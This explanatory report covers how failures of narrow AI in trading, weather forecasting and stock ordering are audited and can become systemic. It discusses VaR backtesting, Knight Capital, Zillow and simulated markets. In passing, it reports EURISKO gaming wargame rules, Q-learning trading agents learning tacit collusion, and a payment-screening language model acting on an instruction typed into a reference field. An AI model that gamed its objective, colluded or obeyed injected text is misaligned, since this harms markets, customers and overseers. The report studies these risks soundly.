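# Narrow AI in finance, weather forecasting and logistics: how contained failures become systemic

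## What narrow AI is and when its risks are systemic

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one defined task, such as executing share orders, forecasting the weather or deciding how much stock a warehouse should hold. General-purpose AI, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, can be applied to almost any task a user can put into words. Narrow systems have been in commercial use for longer. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta et al., 2025) dates the use of algorithms in securities trading back at least twenty years. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer, entered credit scoring, insurance and high-frequency trading in the 2010s.

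Most errors by narrow AI systems stay small, such as a badly timed trade, a shower missed in a forecast, or an extra pallet in a shipment. They become a public concern when they spread or combine until people who never used the system lose a service they need. Whether that happens depends largely on who else relies on the system and how other systems respond to it.

### What the systems do

A narrow AI system is one built or deployed to do one defined task, such as splitting a pension fund's large share orders into small ones. It usually has a bounded objective, meaning a goal stated as one measurable quantity over a limited set of permitted actions. An example is "Buy one million shares by the close at the lowest average price, choosing only the time, the venue and the type of each order", whereas "Invest wisely" is too vague to qualify because it defines neither a measurable quantity nor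 the permitted actions.

An execution algorithm buys those million shares. Its inputs are the size of the order, the deadline and live market data such as prices, volatility and the number of shares on offer, and its output is a stream of small buy orders. It is designed to minimise the extra cost that its own buying causes by pushing up the price. If the share price was $50.00 when the order arrived and the fund pays $50.04 on average, the million shares have cost $40,000 more than they would have at the starting price.

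Machine learning can either provide a forecast for this process or make the decision itself. In the first case, a model might predict that the gap between buying and selling prices is about to widen, and a hand-written rule would then speed up the buying. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm tries different actions, records how each turned out in each state of the market, and increasingly picks the action with the best average result. Foucault and colleagues give the example of Aiden, which Royal Bank of Canada developed to execute orders.

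GraphCast, a learned weather model that Google DeepMind released in 2023, works in a similar way. It takes in temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points on a global grid, both now and six hours ago, and predicts the same quantities six hours ahead. It repeats this step to forecast up to ten days ahead. Its developers trained it to minimise the average squared difference between its predictions and a record of past weather.

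A stock-ordering system works from past sales, current stock, goods already on the way and delivery times. The textbook objective is the expected cost of holding the wrong quantity. Suppose that each unsold unit costs *h* to keep and each missing unit costs *b* in lost profit. Raising the stock level *S* by one unit costs *h* if demand *D* turns out no higher than *S*, and saves *b* if demand turns out higher. The total is lowest where the two balance:

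h × P(D ≤ S) = b × P(D > S), which gives P(D ≤ S) = b / (b + h).

If a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one, the shop should hold enough stock, *S*, to meet demand, *D*, in nine periods out of ten. The learned part is the forecast of *D*, and the output is an order for *S* minus what the shop has in stock or on the way.

The forecast doesn't affect the weather, but the other two outputs can create a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data that the same system or similar ones act on next. A buy order slightly raises the price for the next order, and a shop's order becomes a sales figure in its supplier's forecasting system. In the "quant meltdown" of August 2007, for example, funds that traded on statistical models sold similar holdings, the sales moved prices against them, and the losses led to further sales.

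All three systems are also exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. For a demand model fitted to 2019 sales, conditions shifted in March 2020, when shoppers cleared the shelves of toilet paper. Foucault and colleagues describe a subtler case from Bonelli's research on venture capital. Funds that employed data analysts picked start-ups that were more likely to secure later funding, but the advantage held only for projects whose business descriptions resembled those of past ventures.

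An audit can show which of these things went wrong. It is an independent check of what a system did, whether that met its specification and, if not, why. For the execution algorithm, an examiner could replay the day's market data and compare each order with the fund's instructions.

### Three levels of failure

A failure may go no further than a component's wrong output, or it may harm the firm or agency that uses the component. It may also spread until it impairs a whole service that many others depend on, such as credit, power or freight. Systemic risk is the risk of this third outcome. In the classic example, a bank's collapse frightens other banks into refusing loans to sound businesses.

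| System | Component | Firm or agency | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | It sends orders of the wrong size | The broker loses money on the trades | Prices lose touch with values, and investors cannot trade on reasonable terms |
| Weather model | It puts a storm's landfall in the wrong place | An electricity company stations its repair crews too far away | Power stays off across a region because several companies relied on the same forecast |
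| Stock-ordering system | It projects one week of promotional sales into the future | The retailer pays to store goods it cannot sell | Surplus orders from many retailers fill ports and lorries, and other goods arrive late |

Two accidents on American stock markets show the difference between the failure of a firm and the failure of a service the market provides. Knight Capital was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares at quoted prices, with over 17% of market share on the New York Stock Exchange. Infosys' *The Human Touch in AI-Aided Trading* reports that a new algorithm went wrong in August 2012 and the firm lost over $440 million in 45 minutes. The loss was ruinous for Knight, but other investors could go on trading. An article from the London School of Economics recounts that in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, nearly $1 trillion in market value disappeared within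 minutes, and the market took over half an hour to correct itself. For that half hour, the market failed in its basic service of letting people buy and sell at sensible prices. Both accidents predate the wide use of machine learning in trading, so they are evidence about automation in general.

The amount of money lost does not determine a failure's level, because a modest loss at a firm that settles everyone else's trades could do more damage to the service than a large one at a hedge fund. A failure can also start without a faulty component. Foucault and colleagues imagine a supply-chain system that optimises cash flow by delaying every supplier payment for as long as the rules allow. The system meets its specification, so an audit against that specification would find nothing wrong. Suppliers would complain if one retailer used it, but if most large retailers did, many small suppliers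 could run short of cash in the same month.

### How widely firms use them

The most striking adoption figure for finance is best read as a figure for algorithmic trading in general, about a decade old. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research bulletin of the European Central Bank (ECB), put algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" at 60–70% of equity volume in the United States and other major markets. They cite Foucault and colleagues, where the data that best fit the claim are in a chart from a 2018 Goldman Sachs publication. The chart shows the market share of algorithmic trading by asset class and by region from 2004 to 2016, and it covers algorithms of every kind, including those that follow fixed rules. Foucault and colleagues treat the growing use of AI inside trading algorithms as a separate development,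 and they add that most research on the effects of algorithmic trading predates the use of such tools. The 60–70% figure therefore does not show how much of today's volume depends on machine learning.

Results from other surveys vary widely with the group surveyed. Among Dutch proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, the national markets authority found in 2023 that between 80% and 100% of the respondents' algorithms relied on machine learning. Foucault and colleagues note that it remained unclear whether machine learning only supplied forecasts to fixed trading rules or whether some algorithms learned the strategies themselves. AI use was much less common among traders at asset managers and similar investors. In a North American study summarised in Markets Media's *AI is Growing on Buy-Side Equity Trading Desks* (2025), 15% had already brought internal AI tools into their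 trade execution and another quarter planned to do so within a year. None of these percentages measures trading volume, so they cannot replace the ECB bulletin's number. In ESRB (2025), the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board were still asking for a clearer picture of how widely the financial sector uses AI.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is the broadest recent source on finance as a whole. It surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. About 81% were adopting AI at some level, and 75% were adopting classical machine learning. Many of the uses are narrow in the sense above. For example, 57% of firms had at least a pilot in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling. Participation was voluntary, so the sample probably leans towards firms interested in AI, and the answers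 were the firms' own assessments.

The closest equivalent in logistics is a survey of more than 500 supply-chain professionals by the American trade association MHI (2026) and the consultancy Deloitte. According to ALS's *AI and automation drive supply chain shift in 2026 report* (2026), the survey found that 53% of organisations use AI, with demand and inventory optimisation among the main purposes. ALS is a logistics company summarising the survey, so the figure is best treated as approximate. It also covers AI of any kind, so the share of organisations that let a learned system place orders must be smaller.

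In weather forecasting, a small number of public centres produce the forecasts that everyone else reuses, so the percentage of firms using AI would be a poor measure of adoption. Hurricane forecasters already use learned models in operations.

### General models in narrow roles

The newest systems in these jobs often contain a model that was not built specifically for the job. In the Cambridge survey, 71% of financial firms were adopting generative AI, and 63% had internal workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general models that companies such as OpenAI and Google train and others adapt. In the same survey, 52% reported adopting agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps with little human involvement.

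That last figure combines the 29% of firms that were piloting agents with the 23% that had reached a more mature stage. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) accordingly describes the 52% as "experimenting", but by 30 June 2026 the broadcaster CNA, covering a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden, was describing them as "already using" the technology. Although Breeden was arguing for new rules on AI agents, she said that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks, and that this could change quickly. Logistics appears to be further behind, with 11% of organisations in the MHI survey running agents in production, as Food Logistics reported.

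An agent that only sorts suspicious payments is a narrow AI system because the bank has deployed it for one defined task, but the language model inside it is still general. A conventional fraud model takes in amounts, dates and account histories, outputs a probability of fraud, and is fitted to past cases of fraud. The language model learned to continue text of all kinds, and its developers then tuned it towards answers that people rated well. This training did not minimise fraud losses, so the bank has to bring its own measure of success and test the model against it. The language model's inputs are also harder to confine. A customer can type an instruction into the reference field of a payment, and the language model may act on it, while the conventional model has no input through which an instruction could have any effect.

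Knowing the role is also not enough to predict how the model will fail in it. Anand and colleagues tested this with a simulated mutual fund whose investors were all AI agents. Each agent had to decide whether to redeem its shares or stay invested, and the fund could collapse if the economy was weak or too many investors left. The agents that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive and staying would have paid more. Redeeming always brought a small return, while staying sometimes brought nothing, and each time that happened in training, the algorithm lowered the value it assigned to staying. The agents that used language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When the fund was moderately strong and the better choice depended on what the others did, identical models with identical instructions made different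 choices.

The remedy also differed. Giving each investor a slightly different private signal about the state of the economy made the language models' decisions converge but had no effect on the Q-learning agents. This stylised game is weak evidence of how often real funds would face such a run, but it shows that two systems with the same task and payoffs can need different tests and safeguards.

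For a general model, then, the limits have to come from the system around it. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), a trade body's report on live deployments in British finance, lists behavioural drift among the problems firms are working through. How much drift matters depends on what the firm lets the model do. If the payment-sorting agent can only return "pass", "hold" or "refer to a colleague", a change in its behaviour shows up as a change in the proportions of those three answers. If it can also write to customers, query other databases and release funds, its task is still the same, but the bank has far more to monitor.

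## Why a bounded objective makes failures easier to audit

How much a firm learns from monitoring a system depends largely on the task it has given that system. A pension fund that wants a system to buy a million shares at the lowest average price has already defined most of what it needs to check. By evening it knows how many shares it bought and what it paid, and it can compare its average price with the prices on offer during the day. A customer who asks a chatbot how to save for retirement may wait thirty years to find out whether the answer was good, and will never see how the alternatives would have turned out.

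### What an auditor needs

The fund's auditor starts with a stated objective. Two auditors who calculate the average price from the same trades will get the same number. An open-ended assistant such as a chatbot has no such number. Its developer may want accurate, cautious and quick answers, but more cautious answers are often less useful. Two reviewers can weigh these aims differently and so may disagree about whether anything went wrong.

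The auditor also has to see the outcome, preferably soon. A forecaster can compare today's forecast with tomorrow's thermometer reading, but the developer of an AI assistant seldom learns what happened after a user took its advice. Delay matters because the system keeps acting in the meantime. If a forecast is issued every six hours, a fault affects a few forecasts before someone can spot it, but a lender with a faulty model for five-year loans may grant thousands of them before enough borrowers default to reveal the mistake.

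A single outcome is weak evidence of an execution algorithm's quality, because a good algorithm will overpay on some days when the market moves and a poor one will sometimes get lucky. Repeating the same task many times separates skill from luck, provided the trials don't all depend on the same event. A thousand chatbot conversations can't be pooled this way, since one user wants a contract and the next wants a poem. Developers use fixed sets of test questions instead, but performance on those questions may be a poor guide to how well a chatbot handles everything else people ask.

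An auditor needs logs complete enough to replay a failure and find its cause. The usual method is to run the same version of the software on the same inputs, and change one input at a time until the error disappears. A broker can store all the market data its execution algorithm used. The developer of an AI assistant can store the conversation, but the web pages the assistant retrieved may have changed since. Most language models also generate text partly at random, so a second run can differ from the first.

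A limited set of actions also makes failures easier to audit. The execution algorithm has so few choices that the auditor can list what it could have done instead, and engineers can block any action not on the list. Nobody can write such a list for an assistant that sends emails, runs programs and browses the web.

These conditions are matters of degree, and they depend more on the task than on the technology. The five-year loan model is narrow AI, but its errors can take years to appear. The language model that only sorts payments is easier to audit than the same model in a chat window, because the bank can compare its answers with the frauds that investigators later confirm.

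### Testing a bank's risk model

Banks' estimates of their own trading losses come close to meeting every condition. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a given share of trading days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, its model implies a loss of more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. The bank can compare that figure with the actual result every evening, so VaR is well suited to backtesting, which compares past predictions with what happened.

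The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for bank capital, requires the backtest of banks that calculate their capital with their own models. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank counts its exceptions, the days out of the last 250 on which it lost more than its VaR. It counts them once using actual profits and losses and once using hypothetical ones, which apply each day's prices to the previous evening's positions, and uses the higher count. The hypothetical version excludes trades made during the day, which the model isn't designed to predict. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by keeping poor records.

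A sound 99% model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions a year on average. Luck moves the count around that average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. Adding up the terms from zero to four gives 89.2%, so even a sound model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years. Now suppose the model is too optimistic and covers only 97% of days. It should average 7.5 exceptions a year, but the same sum with 0.03 and 0.97 gives a 12.8% chance of four or fewer.

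The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* works through the possible cut-offs. Three of them show the difficulty:

| Reject the model at | Sound 99% model wrongly rejected | 98% model wrongly accepted | 97% model wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more exceptions | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

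No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so the Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (yellow in older texts), and ten or more in the red zone. The multiplier that helps set the bank's capital is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. The first step, from 1.50 to 1.70, is an increase of about 13%, which is roughly the increase needed to turn a 98% VaR into a 99% VaR if the bank's results follow a normal distribution.

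The bank must also document and explain every exception. This matters most in the amber zone, where the number of exceptions is not enough to tell whether the model is faulty or the year was bad.

With 1,000 days of data and a cut-off of 18 exceptions, the chance of rejecting the sound model and the chance of accepting the 97% model both fall below 2%. But 1,000 trading days is four years, during which the bank may change its positions, model and markets. The formula also assumes that days are independent, while large losses tend to come in clusters. And the count doesn't include the size of each loss, so with a VaR of $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million are each one exception.

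### Scoring a probability forecast

Weather services need a different kind of test, because they want to grade each forecast by how close it came. This is simple for a single number. It is harder for an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show how uncertain the outlook is. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here *y* is the observed value, *X* and *X′* are independent random draws from the forecasts, and E means the average. The score has the same units as the forecast, and lower is better.

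Suppose an ensemble has two members, which forecast 10°C and 14°C, and the thermometer shows 13°C. The members miss by 3 and 1 degrees, so the first average is 2. Two random draws from the ensemble are equally likely to be 10 and 10, 10 and 14, 14 and 10, or 14 and 14, so they differ by 0, 4, 4 or 0 degrees. The second average is also 2, and half of it is 1. The score is 2 − 1 = 1.

The second term rewards a forecaster for admitting real uncertainty. A flat forecast of 12°C would also have scored 1 on the day that reached 13°C. But if the temperature on such days is 10°C half the time and 14°C the other half, the two-member ensemble scores 1 every time and the flat forecast scores 2. Exaggerating the uncertainty worsens the score. An ensemble of 4°C and 20°C would have scored 8 − 4 = 4 on the 13°C day.

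A weather service can calculate this score for thousands of places every day and see within weeks whether a new model beats the old one, although a good average can hide large errors in forecasts of rare, extreme weather.

### Knight Capital and Zillow

Knight Capital's accident is one of the best-documented failures of an automated system. The software was ordinary code that did not learn from data. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight lost over $460 million, somewhat more than the figure Infosys gives.

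The software at fault was a router, which split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using one of its functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code to them.

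On 1 August that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders no matter how many had already gone through. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The bounded objective made the fault easy to define, since a router should never buy more shares than the customer ordered. Knight had no check at the router that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit that was not connected to the controls that could stop orders. Knight's engineers then removed the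 new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had missed all of this in its earlier reviews. In a 2011 assessment, its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, then concluded that the controls satisfied the SEC's rule for brokers with direct market access. That October Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk quoted prices from leftover test data, and it fixed only that system. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the July installation could have prevented the August accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

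The failure stayed mostly within Knight. But in 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

Zillow's failure took longer to show. The American property website began buying homes directly from owners in 2018 to renovate and resell. It had to base each offer on a forecast of the resale price. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices more than six months ahead too hard to predict. In November 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of homes it had overpaid for in the third quarter by about $304 million, warned of another $240–265 million in losses, and announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce (Zillow Group, 2021).

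Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in that quarter. It was therefore making new price forecasts about three times as fast as sales were testing old ones. A single turn in the housing market could also make most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction, so the purchases were not independent trials.

The cause is also less certain than in Knight's case. Zillow's chief executive blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Investors who sued the company allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to buy homes faster, according to the court order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). Zillow's average sale price that quarter was about $387,000, so a 7% increase would be about $27,000, not far below the write-down of about $31,000 for each home it bought. Higher offers could therefore explain a large part of the loss, but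 7% was the alleged maximum and the typical increase may have been much smaller.

An auditor with the algorithm's price, the final offer and the eventual sale price for each home could work out how much of the loss came from the forecast and how much from the managers' decisions. The courts have not yet settled the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court let the investors continue suing as a group, and in August 2026 Zillow (2026) was still asking the Supreme Court to take the case.

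### How American banks validate their models

Most audits of narrow AI systems in banks happen before anything has gone wrong. For fifteen years, the main American reference for them was SR 11-7, a letter issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies asked banks to have each important model challenged by people who understood it and had no stake in its approval.

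Under SR 11-7, validation had three parts. For a VaR model, the first meant examining whether the assumptions made sense, including those about assets that seldom trade. The second meant monitoring the model in use, for example by checking that price data still arrived correctly and that traders had not moved into products it was never built for. The third meant comparing predictions with outcomes, as the Basel backtest does.

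On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the documents the agencies rescinded. The new text, summarised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main elements of validation and also covers models that banks buy from suppliers. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for not following it, so the quality of validation now depends more on the bank's own judgement.

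The guidance applies to quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, and Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that this includes conventional machine learning. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A bank therefore has guidance on how to validate a conventional fraud model that screens payments, but not a language model that does the same job. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of these newer systems.

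The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on any such theory, such as Knight's router. Knight was a broker subject to separate SEC rules, but a bank that validated only its "models" could miss the same fault in its own systems.

### The case for building narrow systems

Some researchers think the advantages of bounded tasks should shape how people build AI in general. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this argument most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he proposed "Comprehensive AI Services". He was answering the common assumption that very capable AI would take the form of a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

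Drexler pointed out that AI development already produces services, such as translating a text or designing a component, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and time. As AI automates more of the research behind these services, the range could grow to cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. In his view, a society could become very capable this way without building one system that pursues open-ended goals. Engineers could test each service separately and compare answers from systems developed independently, while people decided which services to use and for what.

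In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He proposed that governments prevent that combination and encourage "tool AI", which is powerful but lacks at least one of the three.

In finance the argument has support from authors who are otherwise worried about AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, judge AI's suitability for a task by six criteria:

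- whether there is enough data to learn from
- whether the rules stay fixed
- whether the objective is clear
- whether one official could take the decision alone
- whether someone is clearly responsible for the result
- how bad a mistake could be

Fraud detection and routine compliance do well on all six. The paper predicts that AI will outperform people in this kind of work, and the reasons it gives are similar to the conditions for a good audit.

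A practical objection is that a tool built to advise may end up making the decisions. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system able to act and gather its own information will usually outperform one that only advises, so competition pushes firms towards agents. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a similar result from habit. After an AI adviser has been right many times, officials may have no good grounds for overruling it, and in practice it makes the decisions. If they are right, a regulator who approves a system as a narrow tool has to check later whether the people using it are still deciding for themselves.

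### When the test itself falls short

A bounded objective can also be the wrong one, as it was for the system that delayed every supplier payment. Danielsson and Uthemann describe EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat entered in naval wargames in the 1980s. It won by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each of its victories, then told Lenat that he and the program were no longer welcome.

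Risk limits encourage the same behaviour. Suppose a trading desk earns $20,000 almost every day but loses $200 million about once in 500 days. It loses heavily on average, but the large loss comes on only 0.2% of days, well inside the 1% that a 99% VaR allows. A year that includes one will therefore normally show a single exception and a green result. Danielsson and Uthemann note that before the 2008 crisis, the reported capital of institutions that later failed showed no sign of trouble.

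Failures in learned systems are harder to explain. In Knight's case, investigators could name the function, the flag and the server. If a large neural network places a bad order, its log may record the exact inputs and outputs but no reason that a person can follow. Auditors can still measure how often the network goes wrong and test which inputs change its answer. Those results are often enough to decide whether to switch it off, but they are a weaker basis for predicting its behavior in untested conditions.

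The most serious limit is the shortage of crises to test on. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, a country would need more than two centuries to have five crises, while a VaR model can be tested on 250 trading days every year. Pooling countries adds cases, but many of those crises struck several countries at once, so the total overstates the number of independent tests. Crises also differ in their details. The authorities learned only from the 2008 crisis that they needed data on how banks were repackaging risky mortgages.

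Ordinary days are also a poor substitute for the worst days, when firms behave differently. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that financial institutions maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of a thousand and try to survive on the remaining one. A system tested on the 999 days has learned mostly from firms pursuing profit rather than survival.

### Other systems' behaviour

Even a perfect audit of one system leaves out how other systems respond to it. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish exogenous risk, which analysts can estimate from past prices, from endogenous risk, which arises when market participants react to one another. The Basel backtest deals almost entirely with exogenous risk. It calculates hypothetical profit and loss by applying the day's price changes to the bank's positions, taking those changes as given.

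Suppose ten banks hold the same bond, and each has a rule to sell some of it whenever its value at risk (VaR) passes a limit. The price drops, all ten VaR figures pass their limits, and every bank sells. Each bank's auditor finds an accurate model, a sensible limit and a sale that followed the rule. The price falls much further than any bank expected because the other nine are selling too, but no bank's logs contain the other banks' reasons for selling. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall too far, but a bank can't learn from the halt whether its own rule was safe.

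Replaying the day does not solve this. An auditor can rerun one bank's system with a smaller sale and see what that bank would have saved at that day's recorded prices. But the replay keeps the other nine banks' trades the same, even though a smaller sale might have kept the price high enough for some of them not to sell.

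## What trading algorithms learn when they meet each other

The ten banks in that example follow fixed rules, so a regulator who collected all ten could predict how far the bond's price would fall. Learned rules are harder to predict, because what each system learns depends on how the others behave while it is learning. To study this, economists let learning algorithms trade with each other in simulated markets. They often use Q-learning, partly because it is simple enough for a researcher to see what the algorithm has learned.

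### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning algorithm stores what it has learned in a table. Each row is a state, meaning a situation the algorithm can recognise, and each column is an action it can take. The entry, or Q-value, estimates the total profit that will follow if the algorithm takes that action in that state and the best available actions afterwards. A trader that looks only at the last price and chooses between two sizes of order might have this table:

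| Last price | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Near its usual level | 50 | 52 |
| Far from its usual level | 38 | 40 |

The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest value in its row. It then corrects that one entry:

Q ← Q + α[r + γ max Q′ − Q]

*r* is the profit the algorithm has just made, and max Q′ is the highest value in the row where it ends up. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later profit less weight than immediate profit. The bracket is the difference between what the action turned out to be worth and the value already in the table, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference goes into the new entry.

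Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the price is near its usual level. The algorithm places a large order because the entry for a large order is 52 and the entry for a small one is 50. It earns 8, but its order pushes the price far from the usual level, where the highest entry is 40. The order was worth 8 + 0.9 × 40 = 44, so the entry for a large order falls to 52 + 0.1 × (44 − 52) = 51.2. If the same thing happens twice more, the entry drops to 49.8 and the algorithm switches to small orders, even though it has no model of why the price moved.

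An algorithm that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether another action had become better. Q-learning therefore includes exploration, in which the algorithm picks an action at random with some probability. Designers usually start with a lot of exploration and gradually reduce it. They also choose the learning rate, α. At α = 0.1, a result loses half its influence on a table entry after about seven further updates of that entry, while at α = 0.01 it takes about 69. A low rate averages out luck, but the algorithm needs far more rounds to learn.

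If the market doesn't change, a single learner that explores enough and gradually lowers its learning rate will end up with the right values. Adding a second learner removes that guarantee. Suppose algorithm A tries a large order while algorithm B is still choosing at random, and again after B has settled on large orders. The second attempt earns less because B's buying has already pushed up the price. A's table now mixes results from before and after B changed its behavior, and as A adjusts, B's table goes out of date too.

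### Two speculators who know the answer

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to see where such learners end up. They started from a standard economic model of how traders profit from private information, published by Albert Kyle in 1985. A new asset goes on sale in each round and expires at the end of it, like an option on its last day. Four kinds of participant trade it:

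- speculators, who know exactly what the asset will pay
- noise traders, whose random orders have nothing to do with its value
- information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, who buy more when the price is below the asset's long-run average and ignore the latest news
- a market maker, who sets the price to limit both the stock it has to hold and the error in the price

Q-learning algorithms play the speculators, with two in the main experiments and up to nine in others. Each one receives the asset's value in the current round and its value and price in the previous round. With ten possible values, 31 possible prices and 15 possible order sizes, its Q-table has 46,500 entries. The algorithms cannot send messages and have no access to each other's orders.

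Two speculators would earn more if both bought less. Suppose the asset is worth *d* more than average and each unit they buy raises the price by λ. If each chooses its best order given the other's, each buys *d*/(3λ), the price rises by two-thirds of *d*, and each earns *d*²/(9λ). If they acted as a cartel, each would buy only *d*/(4λ), the price would rise by half of *d*, and each would earn *d*²/(8λ), an eighth more. But one speculator could then cheat by raising its order to 3*d*/(8λ), which would add another eighth to its own profit for the round and cut the other's by a quarter. A human cartel therefore normally needs some way to catch and punish cheats.

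Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far the speculators get from competition towards a full cartel:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit the algorithms earn, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the cartel profit. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1.

Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, and each run continued until no speculator's strategy had changed for a million consecutive rounds, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds. When there was very little noise trading, Δ was about 0.75. A perfect cartel of two earns only an eighth more than two competitors, so the algorithms' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Nearly all of the extra profit came from the information-insensitive investors. Other traders also suffer indirectly, because the price reflects less of what the speculators know.

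By the same algebra, a cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times the competitive profit, so larger groups have more to gain from colluding. But collusion was also harder for them. In the quiet market, Δ fell with each speculator added beyond the fourth.

As Dou and colleagues increased the amount of noise trading, Δ fell and then rose. The high values at low and high levels of noise trading had different causes.

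### Price wars without a conversation

In the quiet market, the algorithms had learned a price-trigger strategy. Each one places small orders while the last price looks normal and large orders after it has moved too far. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms unable to see each other's output could sustain a cartel this way, because cheating moves the price and sets off a price war that costs the cheating firm more than it gained.

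Three tests support this reading. In the first, the researchers took fully trained speculators and forced one to place a larger order for one round. That speculator earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and over the following rounds they returned to small orders.

The second test left the speculators alone and added an unexpected noise order. An order only 0.25% the size of a speculator's average order had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off price wars of about the same strength, as expected from a strategy with a threshold. No speculator had cheated in these cases, but the algorithms could see only the price, which doesn't show whose order moved it.

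The third test is the most convincing. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, Δ dropped to zero.

The table above helps explain how algorithms that never reason about each other can arrive at such a strategy. Early in training, the algorithms trade at random, and large orders do better on average against a random opponent, which is why 52 is higher than 50 in the top row. As exploration fades, both algorithms place large orders, the price stays far from its usual level and profits are poor. If each earns 4 a round from then on, that position is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40.

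Occasionally both place small orders and the price returns to normal. A large order now earns 8 once but leads back to the row worth 40, so its entry falls towards 8 + 0.9 × 40 = 44. Once it drops below 50, both algorithms switch to small orders. If small orders then earn each algorithm 5 a round, the value of a small order stays at 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 and neither switches back. In the bottom row, large orders still have the higher value, so a big price move sets off a price war.

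The strategy works only if the price reveals large orders, which requires little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors. When there are few such investors, the market maker relies more on order flow to estimate the asset's value. Speculators then have to trade cautiously to protect their information, and the price mostly reflects noise.

The market has to be extremely quiet. In the market with a Δ of 0.75, the paper's settings imply noise of roughly a thousandth of a speculator's typical order. Price triggers remained the main route until noise reached two or three per cent of such an order. Most real markets are probably much noisier than that, since people trade all day to pay bills, rebalance portfolios or follow an index.

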